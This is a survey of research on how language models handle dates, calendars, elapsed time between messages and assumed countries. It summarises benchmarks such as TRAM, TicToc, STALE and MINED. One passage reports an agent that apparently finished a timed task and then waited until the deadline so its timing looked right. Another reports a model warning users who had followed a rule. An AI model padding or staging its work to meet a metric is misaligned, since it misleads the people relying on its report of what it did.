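Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later tests of temporal reasoning. Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao's TRAM has 526,668 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks, including order, duration, frequency and arithmetic. Test of Time, by Bahare Fatemi and colleagues, has 46,480 questions in two parts. One part covers the order of events and uses invented names such as "E15" so that a model can't recall the answer. The other covers date calculations, schedules and time zones. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions but 67.0% when it has to write short answers. The model scores 66.9% on Test of Time, where strict format rules account for some of the errors.

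Zhou and colleagues generated 1,200 yes/no questions at six levels of difficulty. Their difficulty score is the number of events raised to the power 1.75, multiplied by the average weight of the given relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8 because it merges two events into one, while "overlaps" has a weight of 2. The easiest level has three events and the hardest has 16. Since a model can guess a yes/no answer correctly, the researchers also required it to list its steps and checked each one with a program.

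| Model | Right answer and valid steps, all levels (%) | Right answer and valid steps, hardest level (%) | Right answer, hardest level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 29.5 | 53.0 |

Zhou and colleagues call a right answer with an invalid step "spurious guessing". Their check passes a step only if it gives exactly the relations that are still possible, so a right answer can get this label because one step was true but less precise. In one example that they classify as hallucination, GPT-5-mini compares the starting times of two events. Their instructions did not allow such steps, but comparing starting and ending times is a sound method, and it is how Allen's relations are defined. Some of the 22-point gap between Claude's last two scores may therefore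 come from sound reasoning written in a form the instructions did not allow.

DeepSeek-R1's low score at the hardest level has another cause. It failed to answer 75 of the 200 questions correctly, and in 74 of those cases its reasoning exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens. A higher limit might have changed its score considerably.

### Puzzles that combine facts and dates

A question about dates can be hard because the solver must work with a calendar or because the solver must know certain facts. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, separate these difficulties by writing each puzzle in two versions. In a puzzle of this kind, the solver might have to find every Friday the 13th in a Year of the Tiger while Barack Obama was president. In the first version, the solver has to know that this Year of the Tiger ran from 14 February 2010 to 2 February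 2011, then search the calendar to find the only answer, 13 August 2010. The second version gives the dates of the presidency and the zodiac year, so the solver only has to search the calendar.

The researchers generated 600 puzzles, each with one to six correct dates, and a model had to find all the dates to solve a puzzle. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles with implicit dates and 84.7% of those with explicit dates. GPT-4.1 solved 35.2% and 63.0%. None of the 12 models other than GPT-5 solved more than 37% of the implicit version. GPT-5 solved most puzzles once it had the dates, so most of its errors on the implicit version seem to come from finding the facts or combining them with the calendar reasoning.

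One of the researchers solved about 80% of 30 puzzles using a web browser, which gives only a rough idea of human performance. Adding detailed instructions to reason step by step lowered GPT-5's score on the implicit version to 47.3%. GPT-5 scored 50.1% on a new set of 600 puzzles, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

### Converting between calendars

The calendar is also a context variable, because the same day has a different date in each one. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests conversion between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date a few days or weeks later in another. The researchers set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060.

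Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy. They did much worse on future dates, although the conversion rules are the same. All six were also 4 to 17.5 points more accurate when converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it. Both patterns suggest that the models relied partly on date pairs they had seen in text, since a program that applied the rules would show neither.

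The yes/no questions in SPAN are unreliable because the correct answer is always "yes". Models scored 18.9 points higher on them than on questions that required a date. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the 50% chance of guessing correctly, but a model that always agrees would score 100%.

The Japanese calendar counts years from the start of an era, which usually changes when a new emperor takes the throne. The Heisei era ended in its 31st year, on 30 April 2019, and Reiwa 1 began the next day. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and models built for Japanese converted years almost perfectly between this calendar and the Gregorian one. Calculating dates across a change of era was much harder. When asked for the date ten years after a day in Heisei 27, several models gave the year as Heisei 37, which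 never existed, instead of Reiwa 7.

Someone who can add but doesn't notice that the era has ended would probably make the same mistake. A model that can convert years could avoid it by converting Heisei 27 to 2015, adding ten and converting 2025 back. The prompts did not encourage these steps, because their examples showed only the final date.

One Japanese model with public training data was more accurate on changes of era when dates from the later era appeared more often in that data. The correlation was 0.996, but it is based on only four era changes. Accuracy was 99% for the change from Heisei to Reiwa, 82% for Showa to Heisei, and low for the two earlier changes.

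### How models split dates into tokens

A tokenizer may not split a date between the day, month and year. *Date Fragments* (2025) compares several models on dates written as a row of digits. OLMo splits them into pairs, so 2025 becomes "20" and "25", while Qwen and Gemma split them into single digits. Single digits can make arithmetic easier, but the model then has to work out which digits belong to the day, month and year.

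Three of the same researchers took part in a larger study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026). The team translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote the dates in four formats in each of the five languages. They then measured how badly each model's tokenizer broke up the dates. Gemma 3's tokenizer, for example, splits the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces but keeps the English "October" whole.

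Splitting dates into pieces was the best predictor of errors in languages with little training text, such as Hausa. In languages with a lot of text, errors were better predicted by how accurately a simple linear formula could calculate the year from the model's internal numbers. A model that represents years in order, roughly along a line, can apparently handle a date that has been split.

These are correlations. Models split rare words more often and also learn less about them, so better tokens alone might not help much with Hausa dates. Splitting also doesn't explain why GPT-4o scored 54.3% in English but 70.0% in German and 71.3% in Arabic on versions of the same questions. Some of the difference may come from the marking, which was done by GPT-4o. On a sample of 250 answers, it agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time.

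### How a date steers recall

Without a year, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct completions. If the prompt begins with "In 2010", the answer is Real Madrid, and if it begins with "In 2020", the answer is Juventus. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how a model chooses among the completions when given such a year, which they call an anchor.

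A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens while it processes later ones. The researchers blocked attention to the year from different parts of the prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They found two routes:

1. Through the name: the model combines the year with "Cristiano Ronaldo" in its early and middle layers, then draws on the combined information at the end of the prompt.
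2. Directly: the end of the prompt draws on the year itself, and later layers turn this into a preference for one club.

To test whether the year affects the answer through Ronaldo's name, researchers copied the model's activations at the last token of the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. This raised Real Madrid's score, lowered Juventus's and hardly changed the other clubs' scores. A general "2010" component, estimated from prompts about other people, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model therefore seems to form a representation close to "Ronaldo in 2010" before it retrieves a club.

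Most prompts involve both routes, and their effects roughly add up. How much each route contributes depends on the type of fact. The route through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about who held a position, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

The study explains models' successes better than their failures, because the researchers kept only facts that a model had answered correctly for at least two different years. The four models had seven or eight billion parameters, and every prompt was in English with the year first. The order matters because a token can only draw on earlier ones. In "Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the name comes before the year, so the model can't pass information about the year through the name in the same way. It is not known whether putting the date first makes answers more accurate.

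### Images and dated facts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MINED*, tested 15 models that can read images. They showed each model pictures, for example of a footballer, and asked questions such as which club he played for, specifying the time in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, was right 85.0% of the time when the question gave an exact date, 56.4% when it gave a period and 34.3% when it asked about the present. Its accuracy was 18.7% when the question gave the time indirectly, as in "when Jeff Bezos was CEO of Amazon".

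The low score for the present has more than one cause. Some facts had probably changed after the models' training data ended, so reasoning alone could not have produced the current answer. In other cases, a model may have known the latest fact but given an older one. In a separate count, GPT-4.1 answered four differently worded versions of a question about each fact. It gave the latest answer at least once for 28.0% of the facts. For another 53.5%, it gave an outdated answer but never the latest one.

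A chatbot with web search can still give outdated answers. Columbia Journalism Review found that ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt changed within days, too soon for OpenAI to have retrained the model. The magazine suspects that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

Jiang and colleagues also added passages that were accurate for a different date than the question's. With an outdated passage, the small model Qwen2-VL gave the outdated answer 77.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% without the passage. GPT-4.1 did so 10.6% of the time with the passage and 6.0% without it. Small models in particular seem to copy a relevant-looking fact without checking its date.

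Two other results in *MINED* are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL correctly refused almost every question about an impossible date, such as a player's club in 2075, but a model that refused every question would do just as well. GPT-4.1 put two events in the right order only 15.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that large models overthink this task, but the score could also be this low if the models' answers didn't match the expected wording.

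### What the benchmarks measure

If date calculation is a general skill, training a model on one set of date problems should improve its results on another. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026), using the two parts of Test of Time and TRAM, which they similarly split into questions with and without arithmetic. They trained six models on each of the four sets separately, rewarding correct answers, and tested them on all four.

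Training raised accuracy by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the question set used for training, but changed it by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the set of the same type from the other benchmark. The main exception was within TRAM, where training on arithmetic questions raised the score on TRAM's other questions by 11.1 points. The models' answers showed that this gain came mostly from learning to answer with the letter of an option, which both parts require.

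CivilTime-Bench shows a similar gap. Models trained on its computer-generated questions scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions from the same generator, but 36.6% to 45.2% on everyday-style questions. Phi-4 scored 45.0% on the everyday-style questions without this training, using only a prompt that explained the rules and format.

Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much each question required each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5+. Average ratings for calculation and logic were low, the higher being 1.57. After training on questions about time, the models improved most on questions that mainly required everyday knowledge, social knowledge or text comprehension. The researchers then trained the models on 428 difficult calculation and logic problems unrelated to time. The models improved at both calculation and logic, but their average accuracy on questions about time fell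 by 0.06 points, which is almost no change.

They conclude that current benchmarks mainly reward knowledge of how time usually works. This is convincing for the models they tested, which had 3 to 12 billion parameters. One run with a 32-billion-parameter model gave small and mixed effects, including a 3.7-point gain on Test of Time's arithmetic questions after training on TRAM's. Larger models may have a more general skill that training can strengthen. The questions may also still call for calculation despite the lack of transfer, since a small model may learn a shortcut where a larger one would calculate.

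None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Older results show how quickly scores can become outdated. On SPAN, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 59.3%, compared with 34.5% for the six models in the main test. The 2025 results are useful evidence of which conditions cause errors, such as a change of clocks, an era that has ended or a date that the question only implies. But their low scores do not show that calendar conversion or interval logic is still hard for the best models.

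### Code and calendar tools

Models don't need to do calendar arithmetic themselves if they can run a program. SPAN's "Time Agent", in which GPT-4o writes code that uses a calendar tool, averaged 95.31% accuracy, while GPT-4o with web search reached 43.69%. Search can find a published conversion, but few web pages list the Persian date for an arbitrary day in 2055.

According to Miao and colleagues, the remaining errors came mainly from code that failed to run or contained subtle logic mistakes. The test could not detect errors in the tool because the researchers also used the tool to produce the answer key. The tool's documentation contains at least one apparent mistake. An example gives Chinese New Year 2025 as the 29th day of the first lunar month, but the holiday is by definition the first day of that month. It fell on 29 January in the Gregorian calendar.

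Even a tool that works as designed may follow a different rule from the user's community. Many Muslim communities start a month when someone sights the new moon, so the date can differ by a day between countries. A standard conversion program calculates one date for everyone. Governments also change their time zones and daylight saving rules, and a program with an outdated list will keep applying the old ones.

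Ordinary code can also repeat the mistakes it is meant to prevent. In Python, adding one minute to 01:59 New York time on 8 March 2026 gives 02:00, although clocks there skip from 01:59 to 03:00 that night. Python's date library adds the minute to the clock reading and ignores the change to daylight saving time. Converting to UTC, adding the minute and converting back gives 03:00.

Code cannot supply a missing fact either. Access to a code interpreter lowered GPT-5's score on the implicit version of Wang and Dong's puzzles, with or without web search. A program can list every Friday the 13th in a given period, but the model still has to find the right period.

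A program that receives the wrong input will return a wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. For the flight from Tokyo, a program that subtracts 10:00 from 03:00 returns minus seven hours every time. Developers can make these errors easier to find by having the model record each value's date, place, time zone and calendar before it runs the code, and show them with the answer.

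## Elapsed time in conversations and agent tasks

A model can calculate correctly with dates and still fail to account for the time that has passed since the last message. Suppose an assistant looks up a train and finds that it is on time. The user then asks, "Should I leave for the station now?" The assistant can rely on the earlier result if a minute has passed, but it needs to check again after three hours, even though the conversation may look the same in both cases.

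A language model computes only while it reads a text and writes a reply, so it can't sense the delay between messages. When the next message arrives, the software gives the model the conversation so far as one continuous text. Unless the software adds timestamps, that text is the same after a minute as after a month, so any given reply has the same probability in both cases.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) proposes that models use the length of a text as a stand-in for time. Length is a fair guide to how long a model took to write a reply, because the model writes at a roughly steady speed. But a user can spend an hour on ten words or paste a long article in a second, and pauses between messages add no words, so length is a poor measure of the user's time.

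*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) describes two opposite errors an assistant can make when it can't determine how old its information is. It may rely on an outdated observation, or it may make a needless check, such as looking up the radius of the Earth again.

How long an assistant can trust an observation depends on how often the information changes and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose changes come at random, on average once every *T*. The probability of at least one change within a time *t* of the observation is then 1 − e^(−t/T). If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having to check, a check is worthwhile once this probability exceeds 1 in 20. That takes about three minutes for something that changes once an hour on average, and about a day and a half for something that changes once a month. The assistant can apply this rule only if it knows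 how much time has passed since the observation.

### Estimating how long something took

Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without timing information, the models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by picking the longer text. The researchers then gave the models the length of each reply and false timestamps that assigned the longer reply the shorter time. Two small models followed the timestamps 13% and 16% of the time, while two models trained for reasoning followed them 94% and 99% of the time.

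Models are worse at estimating their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they would need for 68 tasks. The median estimate was about six times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. After finishing tasks that took eight seconds, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 42. A model's speed depends on things the text doesn't contain, such as hardware. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer.

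Newer agents can accurately estimate how long a task took if their records contain clues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a finished task had taken. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see timestamps and other clues about time, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed them. Without the clues, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6.

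An agent that can check the time may still not manage it well. The researchers also asked the agents, all of which had access to a clock, to work on 222 tasks for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Astra was sometimes on time only because it waited. In 14 of its 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it seemed to finish and then paused until the time was up. Requesting the longest time improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks, so stopping early may not lower the score, but an agent that does so should tell the user.

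### Deciding whether to check again

Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc dataset to test whether models check old information when people would. In its 76 scenarios, an assistant can use tools to look things up and sometimes to make changes, such as bookings. The information changes slowly in 29 scenarios (an airline's baggage rules, for example), moderately in 25 (hotel rooms) and quickly in 22 (live auction prices). GPT-4o generated conversations from examples the researchers wrote, and 1,864 passed their checks.

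Each conversation ends with a request that the assistant could handle using an earlier result. The researchers made three versions of each one, which differ only in the gap before the last message. The average gaps were:

| Speed of change | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

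At least five people judged whether the assistant should call a tool or answer directly in each of the 5,592 versions. The researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges clearly agreed, and scored models by the normalized alignment rate:

NAR = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP counts the cases where people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and FN counts the cases where they wanted one but the model didn't make it. TN counts the cases where people wanted a direct answer and the model gave one, and FP counts the cases where they wanted a direct answer but the model called a tool. The rate is therefore the average of the model's accuracy in the two groups. A model that always calls a tool gets 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so its rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

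Without timestamps, the three versions of each conversation are identical, and the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected. With a timestamp on every message, the best score was still below 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, but they did so in both groups, so they were not much better at choosing when to check.

The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed, much as small models treat the length of a reply as a sign of how long it took.

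Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models, an open family from Alibaba, with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning before the answer hardly helped. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, so the reasoning rarely addressed elapsed time. In about a quarter of cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter model called a tool after its reasoning had concluded that it should answer directly. This happened in at most 2% of cases in models with eight billion parameters or more.

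TicToc measures agreement with human judges' preferences, not whether the information had changed. If checks use almost no resources, an assistant should probably make more of them than the judges wanted. TicToc also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

### An appointment that has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant on 1 March about a health check booked for 6 May. The assistant's notes include instructions to fast and bring documents, and the user's plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The paper defines the health check's correct state as upcoming before 6 May and "passed, outcome unknown" after that date, because the user may have attended, missed or moved it. The assistant should drop the preparations and either suggest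 a quiet evening or ask which event the user means.

The researchers collected 940 replies from five models to conversations about such events, including visa interviews and thesis defences. They kept the earlier conversation fixed and varied the date of the user's return and how the model could learn it. The table counts replies 30 or 120 days after the event, except in the last row, which counts only those at 30 days.

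| How the model gets the date | Replies that still treat the event as upcoming |
|---|---|
| It can look at a clock | 73 of 124 (59%) |
| The user's message includes the current date | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| The software inserts a clock reading | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| The software inserts a note stating whether the event date has passed | 0 of 189 |
| The user asks for an answer as of a named date | 0 of 69 |

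Models made most of the errors despite noticing the date. Four of the models show their reasoning, and when they had to find out the date themselves, they checked the clock in 105 of the 112 cases set after the event. Of the 346 replies examined from these models across the first three rows of the table, 342 mentioned in their reasoning that the date had passed, but 116 of those 342 still advised the user to prepare. In the health-check example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May was a month ago, then told the user to write down the appointment details, sleep early and try again tomorrow.

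The same four models could compare dates, and each answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. A longer break did not make the mistake less likely. When the software inserted a clock reading, 18 of 93 replies treated the event as upcoming after 30 days, compared with 30 of 93 after 120 days.

The note that the date had passed removed this error, but in 102 of the 189 replies (54%), the model used words associated with a completed event, often as if the user had attended. The true rate of unfounded assumptions is probably lower, because the researchers' word search also counted hedged mentions. Su and colleagues did not test a fuller note, such as "The date has passed, and there is no record of whether the user attended."

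These rates may not carry over to other conversations. The tested conversations were all artificial and in Chinese, and the stored plan to "try again tomorrow" gave models an easy phrase to repeat. When the researchers generated 48 of the replies several times, the verdict stayed the same in only 35 cases. The scoring was also strict in places, and six replies that correctly dropped the appointment failed because they only asked which event the user meant.

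### Rules that depend on elapsed time

The same mistake can be dangerous when a safety rule depends on the time. In an example from *Before You Continue* (2026), a user is due for a tooth extraction under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has explained that the user may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff for drinking had already passed.

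The researchers tested 13 models on conversations like this one, with rules about medicines, food, drying paint and other everyday matters. When asked directly how much time had passed, the models answered correctly in 92.4% of cases. When the user broke a rule while asking an ordinary question, the models noticed in only 30.5% of cases. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the models missed 62.1% of the violations for which they had calculated the time correctly.

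Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% of violations, and Kimi K3 came second with 47.8%. Claude Opus 5 also gave warnings in 7% of the cases where the user had followed the rule, compared with an average of 2%, so part of its lead came from warning more readily. When the conversation contained no information about time, the right response was to ask, which the models did in 3.7% of cases.

The researchers selected conversations that brought out differences between models, so the 30.5% figure is not an estimate of how often assistants fail ordinary users. Other models scored the replies, and a human annotator agreed only moderately with their verdicts on the main set.

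### Memories that a later message makes outdated

A user's later message can also show that stored information is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest it for this week's commute.

STALE contains 400 such cases with three questions each. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, another contains the false assumption that it does, and the third is an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of all questions right. When the later message concerned the same fact, as with a new flat in another city, the model answered 92% of direct questions correctly. It adapted to the change in 71% of ordinary requests but rejected only 30% of the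 false assumptions. It scored lower on all three types of question when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg.

Chao and colleagues also built a memory system, CUPMem, that reviews old memories whenever a new message arrives and marks some as outdated or unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, the system scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

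Some of STALE's answers are debatable. In one case, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

A system that reviews its memories only when a message arrives also can't detect that a broken leg has healed. After a few months the user may be cycling again, but the memory that they cycle would still be labeled "outdated". The system could store the date of the injury and review the memory after a typical recovery time. *PACMI* (2026) proposes keeping outdated memories as historical records and tracking which memories depend on which.

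### Which step a remedy repairs

To give good advice after a break, an assistant has to get the time, compare it with the relevant date or limit, and adjust its advice. Fixing one step does little if the model fails at another. In the study by Su and colleagues, qwen3-vl-plus never checked the clock after the event and treated it as upcoming in 25 of 26 replies. Adding the date to the user's message cut this to 2 of 28. DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost always checked the clock but still made errors in 21 of 25 replies, and adding the date only reduced this to 11 of 25.

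A date in the system prompt shows the model when "now" is, but not when the user sent the earlier messages. In matched cases from *Before You Continue*, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, and 18.6% when the system prompt gave only the current time and the conversation mentioned the time of the earlier event. The researchers believe that widely used chat products don't timestamp each message, although the software could easily do so.

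*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) tests a way to supply elapsed time without writing it into the text. The software turns the number of seconds into 31 values and uses them to scale and shift the numbers inside the model as it processes the prompt. The researchers trained small added components on tasks such as deciding whether saved data has expired, and left the original three-billion-parameter model unchanged. With the elapsed time supplied, the modified model chose the right action out of four in 93.1% of cases. Without the time it scored 55.1%, and with times taken from other examples it scored 33.2%, usually because it used the wrong time. It scored 50.7% on a type of task that had appeared in training only in combination with others.

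A user can't alter this hidden signal by typing a false date, which could make it useful for security. But a model trained with ordinary written timestamps scored higher, at 98.9%. The original model scored about 37% with or without a written timestamp, so the main benefit came from training the model to use the time, in either form.

**Comparing dates.** Software can compare dates itself, as in the note that eliminated the error about past appointments. Siavoshian and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. Telling the model how much time has passed is less effective. It added at most one to four points to any model's score on TicToc and repaired 45.8% of the missed violations in the 33 scenarios of *Before You Continue*, probably because the models still had to connect the duration with a rule. "35 minutes have passed since the limit" is more useful to the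 patient's assistant than "it is 10:05", but the software can state it only if it has recorded the limit. A limit is easier to record from a calendar entry than from a rule that someone mentioned in passing.

A sentence in the prompt telling models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect on their TicToc results. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most others. Cheng and colleagues then trained five open models of at most eight billion parameters to prefer the responses people had chosen over those they had rejected. After training on 50 of the scenarios, all five models agreed with people much more often on the other 26. This training taught them when to call a tool, which is a simpler decision than how to advise someone about a missed appointment.

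Some models already handle that decision well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash checked the clock every time, and none of its 21 scorable replies treated a past event as upcoming, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash made that mistake in 21 of 25. Su and colleagues don't explain what changed between the two versions.

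## Assumed country and jurisdiction

Someone asks a chatbot how long unemployment insurance lasts. In most US states the answer is up to 26 weeks. In Germany it is up to a year for most workers, and in China it can be two years for people who have paid in for at least ten years. The question is underspecified, meaning it leaves out context needed to answer it. Software can read the date from a clock, but it often has no equally simple way to determine which country's rules apply.

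A chatbot that answers "26 weeks" without naming a country has assumed one. The answer is fluent and correct for most of the United States, so nothing in it shows a reader in Munich that it doesn't apply there. Someone who already knew the German rules would notice the mistake, but would not have needed to ask. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report about accountants who had to correct AI tax advice because it applied US rules to Canadians.

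### How language stands in for country

When a question names no country, a model can infer one only from the wording. English text about unemployment insurance probably mentions US agencies and state laws more often than Irish or Indian ones, so US details are the most likely continuation. The term also suggests the US, since Canadians call their program Employment Insurance and Britons claim Jobseeker's Allowance. Chinese text on the same topic mostly describes Chinese institutions.

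The language a person writes in is evidence of their country, since most people who write in Japanese, for example, live in Japan. English and Spanish are weak evidence because people speak them in many countries. Language also misleads the model about migrants, such as a Chinese nurse in Munich who may ask about German benefits in Chinese.

Post-training may strengthen these assumptions if the people who write and rate the example answers are mostly American. Wang and Suresh discuss both this explanation and the mix of training text, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

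### The same prompts in English and Chinese

The study used 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", with every reference to a country removed. Seven models answered each prompt in English and in Chinese under three conditions, which gave 2,520 answers. The conditions were no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. Four of the models came from US developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (two Qwen models and DeepSeek). An annotator then labelled each answer by the country whose rules or institutions it described.

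The table gives the percentage of answers with each label, over all seven models:

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | None in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
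| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When not told to give one answer, models usually handled the English prompts cautiously, by comparing countries or describing general principles. The instruction to give one answer tripled the share of responses that assumed the US. With the Chinese prompts, it raised the share that got a Chinese framework by about 16 points in the US-developed models and lowered it by about as much in the Chinese-developed ones, which gave more general answers instead. The overall Chinese results therefore hardly changed.

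The language of the prompt affected which country the models assumed more than where the developer was based did. When the models had to give one answer, the Chinese-developed ones assumed the US for 81.1% of English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the US-developed ones. All seven models leaned towards the US in English and towards China in Chinese under every system prompt.

The study can't show how often these assumptions would be wrong, because its prompts didn't come from real users. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so China was a reasonable guess. It would be a worse guess for a service that isn't available in mainland China, since most people who write to it in Chinese live elsewhere.

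The results have other limits. A second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125, but only one person labelled the rest. Developers may add hidden instructions to models offered through an API, so the results may reflect those instructions as well as what the models learned in training. The prompts are headings rather than questions, and real users often reveal more about their situation. The annotators had no label for a clarifying question, so the results don't show how often a model asked which country the user meant.

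### US answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the emergency phone number. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses contained the US answer. The researchers expected 26%, because some countries have the same answer as the US.

In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the US one. In 6.5%, it gave the US answer instead of the local one. For example, a model answered a French question about when "the constitution" was signed with the date of the US Constitution.

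The gap between 50% and 26% somewhat overstates the preference for the US. The expected figure assumes that each response gives one country's answer, but models often listed several, and each extra answer is another chance to match the US one. Post-trained models listed more answers than their base versions and included the US answer more often. Post-training therefore seems to contribute to the US default, at least partly by encouraging longer lists.

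These questions all depend on the country, but many of the questions people ask do not. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann et al., 2026) had three models answer English questions from real chats and found an unjustified US perspective in 9.1% of answers. With web search the figure was 13.1%, although one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, improved. A search for "how long does unemployment insurance last" omits the country, just as the original question does, and can easily return American pages.

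*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose best answers depend on something about the invented user asking them. For example, the best answer to a request for a reliable mobile carrier depends on the user's country. When models had no information about the user, they mostly assumed the United States or another Western country instead of asking or pointing out the ambiguity. On average over four models, only 9.8% of answers to location questions suited the user's country. The scoring seems to have counted general answers as failures too, so the rest were not all wrong. When the prompt stated the country, 99.7% suited it, so nearly all the failures came from missing context rather than missing knowledge.

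When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, some models still gave the US answer. US answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in more accurate models.

### Location in answers that don't need it

A model that knows the user's country may also use it when it is irrelevant to the request. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested five models on 100 requests unrelated to place, each combined with 193 countries. Asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote that time "is a tide in Kiribati".

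Without a location, at most 0.04% of answers contained such a reference. When a short user profile before the request named the country, the share ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-nano to 22.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the country in the system prompt, it ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama. That system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local details. The user profile didn't include this instruction, so the instruction can't explain all of the effect.

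Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" had some influence. Llama sometimes treated the word as a place name and wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

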